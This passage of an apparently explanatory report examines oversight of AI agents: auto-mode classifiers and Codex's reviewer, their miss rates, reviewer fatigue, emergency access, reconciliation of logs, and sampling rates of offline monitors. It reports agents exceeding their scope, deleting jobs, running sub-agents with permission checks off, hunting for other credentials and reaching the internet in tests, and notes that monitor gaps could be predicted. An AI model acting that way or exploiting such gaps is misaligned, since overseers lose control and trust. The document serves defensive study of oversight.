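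| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | 24 | 8% | 2% |

The gap between 81% and 70% comes from actions that were not checked. The test environments kept their job and file-storage records in ordinary project files, which auto mode lets the agent edit without a check. A company that keeps live operational data in a project folder needs a separate check on changes to that data.

Most of the remaining difference comes from the cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's overeager actions arose by accident in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues say their rates aren't directly comparable with the 17%.

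What counts as a miss is also open to question. Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. But when Yang and colleagues examined the 143 out-of-scope actions from their own runs with the three products, they found that 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, the key let users delete only their own files, but the request never said so, and a person reading it would also have had to guess.

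This excuses the classifier only in part. Anthropic's own principle is that whatever the user hasn't authorised is off limits, so a vague request should have led to a block or a question. But it does suggest a remedy. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules and submitted the same actions again, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%. (The 67% is higher than the 54% in the table because the classifier's answers vary: it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three passes.)

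Replacing the classifier with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reduced misses to one in 24, but only because the model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on another set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

Tool results, which Anthropic withholds from the reviewer, helped once the rules were explicit. In a common test procedure run with nine models, misses on forbidden job cancellations fell from 60% to 4% when the reviewer could read earlier results, because a job number alone doesn't show who owns the job. Anthropic's reason for withholding results still holds, since none of these tests showed the reviewer hostile text.

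### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI's Codex relies first on its sandbox. An automated reviewer checks an action only when the agent asks to cross the sandbox boundary, for instance to use the network or write outside its folders. In OpenAI's example, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

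The reviewer is itself an agent. According to OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, it reads a shortened transcript that includes the main agent's visible messages and tool results, and it can run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It doesn't read the main agent's hidden reasoning. It has more information than Claude Code's classifier but is more exposed to persuasion and hostile text. Codex ends the main agent's turn after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last fifty it reviewed.

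Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests and caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. Its 9.7% miss rate is lower than Anthropic's 17% on real cases, but the synthetic cases may be easier. On Yang and colleagues' ambiguous requests, Codex missed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions (93%) and blocked 10% of the permitted ones.

This is partly because the two companies ask their reviewers somewhat different questions. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones with enough authorisation. After Yang and colleagues stated the scope, the reviewer correctly rated 76 of the 84 actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered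 medium-risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. This may be acceptable to someone who wants review to prevent disasters, but probably not to the colleague whose files the agent deleted.

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison of the two products under attack from hostile web content. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with auto-review. However, Claude models resisted nearly every attempt without any reviewer, so the result reflects the models more than the review. OpenAI has since released a new version. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review guarantees nothing and isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

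### How much one reviewer can handle

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a reviewer tires. The simulation assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs and stays reliable for the first C requests. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. For the request in position ℓ,

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

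Turan had a model score the risk of 125 agent actions, many chosen to be difficult, and showed a simulated reviewer those above a threshold. A lower threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous actions but also tires the reviewer sooner.

| Requests before fatigue (C) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
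|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result comes from a simulation, not a trial on people. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers suggests that fatigue is real, but Turan chose the shape of the curve, and a reviewer whose reliability only ever falls will do better with fewer requests. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, as needing approval or outright refusal, so the safest share to review, 64%, happens to be close to the share of dangerous actions. That share is tiny in ordinary work, so a company should not aim to review 64% of its agents' actions.

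Turan also measured how far raters agree about risk, using Fleiss' kappa. It compares the agreement observed, P, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval and forbidden. Their agreement score was 0.52, which is only moderate on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Some disagreement was built into the roles, and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe while the cautious one called 45 safe. Human colleagues might agree more or less than this, but a company can't assume that two of its reviewers would send the same actions back.

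Because reviewers have limited capacity, it makes sense to limit each reviewer's queue. If seeded tests show that reviewers stay alert for about 50 requests a day, 720 requests a day need 15 reviewers. Few companies will pay for that many, so the limit pushes them to sort requests better or automate more.

Filtering also raises the share of dangerous actions among those a reviewer sees. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and that a company sends everything auto mode blocks to a person. At the error rates Anthropic reported in March, the person would receive about 40 harmless actions and 17 dangerous ones. About 30% of the queue would be dangerous, compared with 0.2% without the filter. This should help the reviewer, since people miss fewer targets when targets are common. However, the other three dangerous actions would run without anyone having seen them.

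The company also has to decide what happens when the queue is full. AWS recommends monitoring the queue's length and setting a time limit, after which a request passes to a second reviewer or falls back to a safe default. Treating unanswered requests as approved lets actions through without review when the queue is long, while treating them as refused slows the agents to their reviewers' pace. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents may overwhelm oversight faster than people can intervene.

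### What a review request must show

Even a short queue achieves little if the reviewer can't judge what is in it. A request should show the action's effect, whether anyone can undo it, who it affects and where the authority for it comes from. For the customer deletion:

| | Too little | Enough to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect** | "Run cleanup script" | Permanently erases 40,000 customer records; list attached |
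| **Reversibility** | "Backup available" | Last tested backup: 2 a.m. today. Restoring it would lose today's orders |
| **Affected parties** | "Inactive customers" | 212 of them have unpaid invoices, which the finance team is pursuing |
| **Source of authority** | "Requested by user" | A sales manager asked to "tidy up old customers"; the agent chose permanent deletion |

Software should measure an action's effect where it can, because the agent's description may be wrong. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in a container with the network switched off and records what changes. It then gives an automated reviewer a short report, which in one example was 3.4 kilobytes, compared with 165 kilobytes for the full record. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

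In tests on 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed files, Caper let harm through in 7.8%. Six existing systems, including auto mode, let harm through in 35.3% to 94.1%. Caper also blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, while reviewers that read only text tended to block both versions alike. The approver was a model, so the tests don't show whether people would use such reports equally well. A database can carry out a deletion, count the rows and then cancel it, but some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be rehearsed this way because they can't be undone.

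A request for approval should specify who the action will affect. Hsu and colleagues require that the approver at T2 see the particular resource the action will change. If the action affects 40,000 named people, "the customer table" would hardly meet that standard.

Designers of these screens most often neglect the source of authority, I suspect because it seems obvious while the user is typing. Yang and colleagues' results show that it is often unclear. The request should quote what the user asked for and separately mark what the agent inferred. AWS also wants the reviewer to see the agent's reasoning. The reasoning can explain an odd-looking command but can also mislead, so a sensible compromise is to put the measured facts first and label the reasoning as the agent's own account.

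### Does an automated reviewer count as human oversight?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties will not apply to most coding agents, but they would generally apply to an agent that scores people's creditworthiness, although the Act exempts fraud detection.

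Suppose a bank runs such a credit agent behind an automated reviewer, and three actions in 10,000 reach an employee. This arguably fails Article 14, which refers to oversight by natural persons, because the reviewer is another AI system whose own errors somebody has to watch for. The employee can't reverse any of the other 9,997 actions, because nobody knows about them. A reviewer built on a similar model to the agent may also share its blind spots.

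The opposing argument is that Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, and that under it oversight measures should fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Where the legislators wanted people to confirm individual results, they made that explicit. For remote biometric identification, the article normally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. On this reading, an employee who sets the reviewer's rules, monitors its results and can halt the agent is overseeing the system. The word "effectively" also supports this reading, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's human testers refused.

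The second argument shows that a person needn't approve every action and that an automated reviewer can be one of the tools of human oversight. But the bank still needs a person with the time, knowledge and authority to use that tool, and that person has to be able to find out what the reviewer lets through. Reading a random sample won't do much, because if three dangerous actions are hidden among the 9,997, a sample of 200 has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. Seeded tests would reveal the miss rate much faster.

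An employee who approves every action by hand without reading it would not satisfy Article 14 either. Hsu and colleagues apply the same standard to their own tiers, rejecting a bank's claim that people approve an agent's material actions if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance".

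## Emergency access, overrides and exemptions

Most oversight channels need a permitted way to act without prior approval, because waiting can do harm when no reviewer, whether a person or a model, can be reached. For example, an engineer may need to fix a fault that stops customers from logging in while the only approver is asleep. Hospitals face the same difficulty when a doctor suddenly needs a new patient's records.

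Whether to wait depends on the action as well as on the emergency. Suppose an outage costs D dollars a minute and the approver will take t minutes to answer. Suppose also that the action has a probability p of being a mistake that the approver would catch, and that the mistake would cost H dollars. Waiting is worthwhile only if

pH > Dt

Suppose an outage costs a company $200 a minute, and an engineer would have to wait 90 minutes for someone to review a fix. The wait would cost $18,000. If the engineer wants to cancel a stuck job, with perhaps a 1% chance of a $50,000 mistake, review saves an expected $500, so the engineer should act at once. If the engineer wants to overwrite the live database with last night's backup, with a 10% chance of a $400,000 mistake, review saves an expected $40,000, so the engineer should keep phoning for a reviewer. Nobody will do this calculation during an outage,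 so the company has to decide in advance which actions its emergency route allows.

### Emergency access during an outage

The deletion job freezes the customer database at three in the morning, but this time the company has prepared an emergency route with six safeguards.

| Safeguard | During the outage | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Named user | The engineer signs in with a personal account and a security key | A shared password shows only that someone on the team acted |
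| Stated reason | The engineer types "Deletion job has locked logins, cancelling it" | A later reviewer has nothing to compare the actions with |
| Narrow scope | The session can cancel jobs and release locks, but can't delete or export records | A login problem opens the whole database |
| Automatic expiry | The session ends after an hour | Emergency access turns into a standing permission |
| Immediate alert | The security team and the data manager get a message when the session opens | An intruder who finds the route has until morning |
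| Review afterwards | The next day, a colleague compares the log with the stated reason | Nobody learns whether the access was justified, or why the job froze the database |

Each safeguard can hinder the engineer. Cancelling the job may leave half the records deleted, and the engineer can't restore them because the session's scope is too narrow. The company could offer a wider emergency route that requires two people, as Google does for its most sensitive services. The one-hour session may also expire in the middle of a repair, so it should be easy to renew, though each renewal should send another alert.

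*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013), a study of emergency access to genetic reports, describes alerting a responsible person by email, text message or phone call. That person or someone else can then investigate whether the access was justified. The alert is useful only if it reaches someone who is awake, so an email sent at three in the morning would do little more than add to the record.

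The company should probably not let agents open the emergency route by themselves. An agent that has just been refused can easily write a reason that sounds urgent, and some agents already look for other credentials when a login fails. An agent that notices the outage can page the engineer instead.

### When exceptions become routine

Reviewing emergency access afterwards is practical only while such access is rare. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital's electronic patient records. Staff could normally open only the records their role allowed, but they could use exception mechanisms when they needed others. The study found that staff used these mechanisms so often and so widely that their use was no longer exceptional.

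The hospital had given up prior approval in return for auditing the log for misuse afterwards. The volume of exceptions made that audit infeasible, and many of the reasons in the log were standard phrases from a list or too vague to help.

If review time stays fixed, the share of emergency access cases that get reviewed falls as the number of cases grows. Suppose a company gives someone five hours a week to review these cases, enough for 20 at fifteen minutes each. If there are ten cases a week, the reviewer can check all of them. If there are 2,000, the reviewer can check 1%, and if those are chosen at random, someone who misuses emergency access five times has only about a 5% chance of having any of the five reviewed.

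The staff may have been treating patients whose care didn't follow the pattern that the access rules assumed, so the study doesn't show that they were misusing records. It also covers one hospital two decades ago, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. But where staff had given informative reasons, Rostad and Edsberg could use them to work out how the system might meet the same needs without an exception. A company can do the same with its emergency log. If engineers open the emergency route every week to cancel stuck jobs, cancelling a stuck job should become an ordinary operation that needs no approval.

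A list of standard reasons is quicker to use during an outage, but it hides this kind of information. One compromise is to let the engineer pick a reason from a short list at the time and require a fuller explanation the next day.

### Citigroup's mistaken trade

The safety of an override depends on which warnings or blocks a person can dismiss. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary mistyped an order and dismissed hundreds of warnings about it. Two UK regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million in 2024.

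The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes two kinds of limit in the bank's order system. "Hard" blocks stopped a trade, and individual traders couldn't override them. "Soft" blocks produced warnings that traders could dismiss.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system built a basket of 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion. The trader then checked only one field. Because a price feed was down, the system had used an index price of −1 for that field, which showed −58,000,000 and looked right. Other fields showed the true value.

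A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks. Only 18 fitted in the window, and the trader would have needed 39 more screens to read the rest. The trader could select "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down. One of the soft limits applied to the total value of the basket, but its message gave no figure because the price data was missing.

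| Control | Could the trader dismiss it? | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares for each order | No | 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Warnings about order size, daily trading volume and the basket's total value | Yes, all with one click | Nothing |
| Final confirmation box showing about $196 billion | Yes | Nothing |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | No | 7 orders worth $7 billion |
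| Automatic suspensions during trading | No, but a monitoring desk could release the orders | 242 orders worth $163 billion, many after some shares had sold |

The trading program sold the shares in small slices, which limited the damage. After about fourteen minutes the trader noticed an unexpected position and cancelled the rest of the order. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

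The trader got past every control that could be dismissed. Both regulators criticised the unreadable list, but a clearer one might not have been enough, because the trader also clicked "OK" on the confirmation box that followed, which was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended value. Making the trader type the total before proceeding might have worked better, though people can learn to do that without thinking too.

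The hard blocks applied to each order separately, so they removed the largest orders but let the rest of an obviously mistaken basket continue. Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket, set at $4 billion by 2022, but London had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident.

Even a $4 billion block catches only very large mistakes. If the trader had added one extra zero, the basket would have been worth $580 million and triggered only soft warnings. A lower limit catches more errors but also stops more legitimate trades, and people then ask for exemptions. But Citigroup's ordinary business may not have needed such high limits, since three days after the incident it cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

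Staff had also weakened one of the automatic suspensions, which paused trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. They raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the mistaken trade more than two years later. The firm then restored the 5% threshold within four days. According to the FCA, the lower threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. The original decision may well have been sensible, but it had no expiry date to prompt a review.

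### Absolute refusals in auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode also has refusals that the user can't override, which Anthropic calls "hard denies". For example, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Organisations can add their own rules. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do.

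The agent's refusal of a forbidden action is absolute in auto mode, but the user can still switch to another mode or run the command by hand. At Citigroup, by contrast, a trader who met a hard block could not simply switch it off and send the same order through the same system.

Anthropic's arrangement is reasonable because a developer may need to publish code, and someone who runs the command personally has at least made a deliberate decision. The arrangement also prevents an agent from treating a vague instruction as permission to leak data. But a user who has just been refused is likely to be impatient, and a command run in a separate terminal doesn't pass through the agent's review or appear in its session log.

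Switching out of auto mode can also allow far more than the one action the user wanted, because it restores broad allow-rules, such as one that permits any Python command. A developer who switches to manual approval for one upload may let the agent run Python without asking for the rest of the afternoon. A better exception would cover only that upload, record who allowed it and then restore auto mode.

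### The exemption for human-feedback traffic

The trader in the Citigroup case received warnings and dismissed them, whereas a setting at Anthropic stopped warnings from reaching anyone for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the failure in August 2026 in a report on the risks of its models, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes it in detail.

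AI companies pay people to converse with their models and judge the answers, and use the results in training. Anthropic hires many of these people through outside vendors. In May 2025, it began deploying models with classifiers that block certain biological content, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people used the platforms during that period and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these users, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

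The cause was a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off blocking, which can be a reasonable exemption for staff who are testing a model. But the contractors' traffic also carried the flag, so it bypassed blocking without the contractors doing anything. The flag also turned off the logging of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. No alert reached a reviewer, and nothing in the ordinary records showed that anything was missing.

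After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search the conversations from the whole period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

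This result is reassuring but has limits. A search by a model can miss things, and Anthropic had to run it up to eleven months late, when it could no longer stop anyone. The search was possible only because the company still had the conversations. Anthropic concluded that other such gaps were now more likely to exist. It had not considered the feedback platforms in its February 2026 risk assessment, published while the gap was open. It has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

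### Recording what the gate lets through

Actions that are exempt from blocking should still be recorded. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure, recommends that the log keep running when someone switches off blocking, whether for testing or in an emergency. In practice, this means having separate settings for blocking and recording, with the recording setting controlled by someone who has no need to switch off blocking.

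If the flag had left the logging on, the mistake would probably have been found much sooner. Sonnet 5's 1,197 high-risk transcripts average between three and four a day. The original classifiers might have flagged a different number, but anyone who read a few weeks of flagged conversations would have had a good chance of noticing that some came from outside contractors. Anthropic could also have counted the accounts that carried the flag without reading any conversations. Finding 50,000 outsiders among them should have been a surprise, since the exemption was meant for the company's own staff.

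*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a case from the same disclosure in which an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent launched sub-agents with permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and only this deletion drew attention to the sub-agents. Anthropic believes the sub-agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record that could confirm this.

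Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks. At the end of August, it said it was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Logs of exempt activity may contain customers' data or confidential research, and running a classifier costs money even if its verdicts block nothing. A log can also grow too large for anyone to audit, as the Norwegian hospital found. A company can reduce these problems by restricting access to the full record and sending reviewers a short weekly summary of each exemption, with its owner, its expiry date, the number of accounts using it and the number of actions it let through that the gate would have blocked. If the last number is always zero, the company may not need the exemption, or the recording may have stopped working.

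### Would it be safer to allow no exceptions?

All these failures partly support the case for allowing no exceptions. An emergency account is another credential for an intruder to steal or an agent to find. Exceptions spread to people who weren't meant to have them, as at Anthropic, or to situations that aren't emergencies, as seems to have happened at the hospital. At Citigroup, a hard block on the whole basket would have prevented a mistake that dismissible warnings did not.

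The opposing argument is that people who have no official exception will invent one, as the office workers did when they borrowed colleagues' logins. Similarly, if the on-call engineer has no emergency account, someone on the team will probably keep an unofficial copy of an administrator's password. Hidden exceptions are also harder to audit. Koppel and colleagues could count the nurses' official overrides but not their scans of copied barcodes.

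The nurses' behaviour also shows the limits of this argument. They had an official override but still used hidden workarounds, perhaps because the copied barcode was quicker or drew less attention. To replace a hidden workaround, an official exception has to be easier to use, and people have to trust that they won't be punished for using it honestly. None of these studies compares the same workplace with and without an official exception, so they can't show how many hidden workarounds it would replace.

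The two positions are closer than they look. Complete mediation requires a check on every action, but the check doesn't have to be a person's approval. During the outage, the executor that normally handles deletions can also handle the emergency request. It can verify the engineer's identity, refuse anything outside the session's scope, log each command and end the session after an hour. The engineer can then act without waiting for the data manager, and every command is still checked, whereas using an administrator's password kept in a drawer would bypass the checks too.

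A company can still refuse any exception for actions that are irreversible and rarely urgent. Permanently erasing 40,000 customer records can almost always wait until morning, so the executor can block it even in a claimed emergency, and changing that rule can require two administrators. Urgent deletions are harder to handle, such as when a customer's private details appear on a public page. The engineer usually only needs to hide the details immediately, and the permanent deletion can wait for the data manager.

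## Finding actions that went around review

Opening the emergency route leaves a record, but an engineer who logs in with an old administrator password may leave no trace in the gate's log, because the gate logs only the requests that reach it. If Tuesday's log shows 500 requests and 500 decisions, it would look the same whether no actions bypassed the gate that day or fifty deletions did.

An empty log is also hard to interpret, because it can mean either that there was nothing to log or that the gate was disconnected. The Next Web reported that at Anthropic, the flag that turned off blocking for human-feedback traffic also turned off logging. Eleven months without an alert therefore didn't show whether there had been anything to log.

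To find off-path actions, a company needs a second record that doesn't depend on the gate. The best source is usually the system the action changes. Most databases can log every change, whichever program requested it. An email server can list the messages it has sent, and a firewall can list the connections it has allowed. The company has to protect these records from editing, just as it protects the executor's log.

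After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic in a follow-up letter whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Such logs might have exposed the problem early. The environments should have had no internet access, so any connection to an outside address other than the model's own API would have been a warning.

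### Matching changes to approvals

Reconciliation means comparing an independent record of what happened with the record of what people approved. Bookkeepers do this when they check a company's ledger against its bank statement. For the customer database, it takes six steps:

1. Collect every change to the database over a fixed period, with the account that made it, the operation, the customers affected and the time.
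2. Collect every approval that was valid during that period.
3. Match each change to an approval with the same actor, action and target. The approval must come before the change and must not have expired.
4. List every change, or part of a change, that has no match.
5. Remove known automatic changes from the list.
6. Investigate the rest.

Suppose the data manager gave four approvals on Tuesday:

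| Approval | Who may act | What they may do | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Executor | Mark 412 listed customers as deleted | 10:00–11:00 |
| B | Executor | Permanently erase 300 listed customers | 13:00–14:00 |
| C | Executor | Delete 6 listed test accounts | 14:30–15:30 |
| D | On-call engineer | Restore 25 listed customers from a backup | 16:40–17:40 |

The database's own log shows five changes:

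| Time | Account | Change | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Nightly job | Removed 1,150 expired password-reset codes | No approval, but a known automatic change |
| 10:12 | Executor | Marked 412 customers as deleted | Matches A |
| 13:20 | Executor | Erased 340 customers | B covers 300; 40 have no match |
| 15:05 | On-call engineer | Restored 25 customers | No match; D came 95 minutes later |
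| 17:31 | Administrator | Deleted 18 customers | No match |

At 13:20 the executor deleted 340 customer records, although the manager had approved only 300. The other 40 were branch offices, which the database automatically deletes along with their parent company. The executor's log may show only 300 deletions, because many databases leave these automatic deletions out of the count they report, and only the database's own record shows the other 40.

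At 15:05 the on-call engineer restored 25 customers and asked for approval afterwards. Software that compared only the actor, action and target would match this change to approval D and drop it from the list, but the time check keeps it there because the approval came after the change. The repair may well have been right, though no reviewer could have stopped it. If the engineer had opened an emergency session, the record of that session could have taken the place of an approval.

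The investigation should start with the deletion of 18 customers at 17:31, because nothing explains it. An administrator may have been doing maintenance, an agent may have found the password, or an intruder may have stolen it. The database log can't show which of these happened, because it records only the account and not who used it. The investigator would next find out which machine made the connection and ask everyone who has the password about the deletion.

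Approval C, by contrast, has no matching change. The job may have failed, leaving the test accounts in place. But if the accounts are gone, the database log is missing an entry, and the company can't rely on that log to find anything else. It is therefore worth looking for approvals without changes as well as changes without approvals.

The software also has to compare individual customer numbers, not just totals. If the executor had marked 412 customers who weren't on the list, the totals would still match.

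Some mismatches will be harmless. Two computers' clocks may differ by a few seconds, or one approved job may appear in the log as several changes. If a database has 10,000 changes a day and 0.5% of them fail to match for such reasons, someone has 50 false leads to check, which takes twelve and a half hours at fifteen minutes each. The executor can prevent many of these mismatches by writing the approval number into each change it makes.

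Each entry on the list of automatic changes is an exemption, so it should be narrow, even though it is tempting to add any change that causes trouble. "The nightly job removes up to 5,000 expired reset codes" is a safe entry, whereas "ignore the nightly job" would hide the deletion of every customer record if someone changed the job's script.

How often the company should reconcile depends on how long it can undo a change. In this example, deleted customer records can be recovered for thirty days, so a nightly comparison leaves plenty of time to restore them. A quarterly comparison would find many of the deletions that went around review only after the data could no longer be recovered.

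### What reconciliation leaves out

Copying the customer list to an outside service changes nothing in the database, so a log of changes won't show it. To catch copying, the company also needs records of reads and network traffic, which are usually much larger. Reconciliation doesn't detect rubber-stamping either, because a deletion that the manager approved without reading the request still matches its approval.

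The search can also miss a place where actions happen. After its test incidents, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose the results quickly, it relied on an agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found that set in August 2026 while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. A company that reconciles its main database every night could similarly overlook an old copy on a forgotten server.

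Much of what agents do has no approval to match it against. A coding agent may run thousands of commands in a sandbox without anyone approving each one. AI companies use offline monitoring for this kind of work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that a separate model reads transcripts of what agents have already done and flags suspicious activity, which people then examine.

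### Checking a sample of actions

Reading every transcript costs money, so the monitor may check only a sample. If it checks each action independently with probability s, it skips any one action with probability 1 − s and skips all of n actions with probability (1 − s)^n. The chance that it checks at least one of them is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^n

| Share of actions checked | 1 action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
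|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Sampling even a small share of actions will probably catch repeated behavior, such as an agent using a forbidden password a thousand times, but it will almost certainly miss something that happens once. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a single command that erases a database has a 499 in 500 chance of being left out of the sample.

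AI companies' own safety arguments rely on similar reasoning. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, paraphrases Anthropic as arguing that a model that wanted to do serious harm would have to think about it many times before succeeding once, and would get caught at least once along the way. thezvi is sceptical, partly because the misbehaviour that companies already detect and tolerate may not look very different from the dangerous kind.

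The formula also assumes that each action is sampled independently, which is often untrue. Suppose the software samples whole sessions instead of single actions, and all 100 forbidden actions happen in one session. At a 0.2% sampling rate, the chance of checking any of them is then 0.2%, not 18%. An average can hide the same problem. "We check 25% of actions" could mean that the monitor reads a random quarter of each agent's actions, or that it reads every action from a random quarter of the agents. If one agent takes ten forbidden actions, the chance of checking at least one is 94% in the first case and 25% in the second.

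A monitor may also check a dangerous action without recognising it as dangerous. If it recognises only half of the dangerous actions it reads, s falls by half, and the 94% in the table becomes 74%. Even the 74% assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. A monitor that misjudges one deletion will probably misjudge others of the same kind, however many it reads.

Some harm only becomes visible across many steps. If an agent deletes 500 customers a day for eighty days, a monitor that reads one action at a time might pass every deletion. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, the company added monitoring of trajectories, the full sequences of steps in a task.

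### Coverage at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives sampling rates, as of mid-July, for its own staff's use of AI. thezvi quotes them, and ai.rud.is lists them in a table. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote. A second, which uses a newer model, also reads what the agent received.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking, from the most common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
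| Other output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding harnesses | Input and output | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. Roughly half of the text from agent harnesses passes through the second monitor at some point, according to ai.rud.is. Other software then filters out common false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week.

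The rates cover most internal users, and Anthropic left some non-coding work out of the monitoring. It logged most of that work, so someone could search it later. Anthropic also acknowledges that a sufficiently capable model could in principle predict some of what the monitors don't cover. By the end of August, it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its frontier models.

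thezvi suggests giving every output, however harmless it seems, a small random chance of a check, so that no type of work is completely exempt. This would be cheap, and it would occasionally find something that nobody had thought to look for. It would do little against rare actions, though. At 0.02%, an agent would have to take about 15,000 forbidden actions before the chance of checking one reached 95%.

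OpenAI said in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was outside its monitoring. Its monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, and the company sent the more severe cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI's figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's mixture of rates, because it covered only coding, while Anthropic's rates covered several kinds of use.

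OpenAI said the unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom and local setups, so a developer with an unusual setup might have had every session go unmonitored while the company-wide figure stayed at 99.9%. In October two outside testers reported gaps in the system as it stood in July (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). OpenAI says it has since extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run.

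Monitoring one activity closely doesn't catch problems in another. Anthropic closely monitored its engineers' coding agents but didn't notice that models in cybersecurity tests had reached the open internet until OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, which prompted Anthropic to look. thezvi cites this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice if its models went badly wrong. Anthropic concedes that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, though it monitored some high-risk tests in real time.

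### An agent that nobody logged

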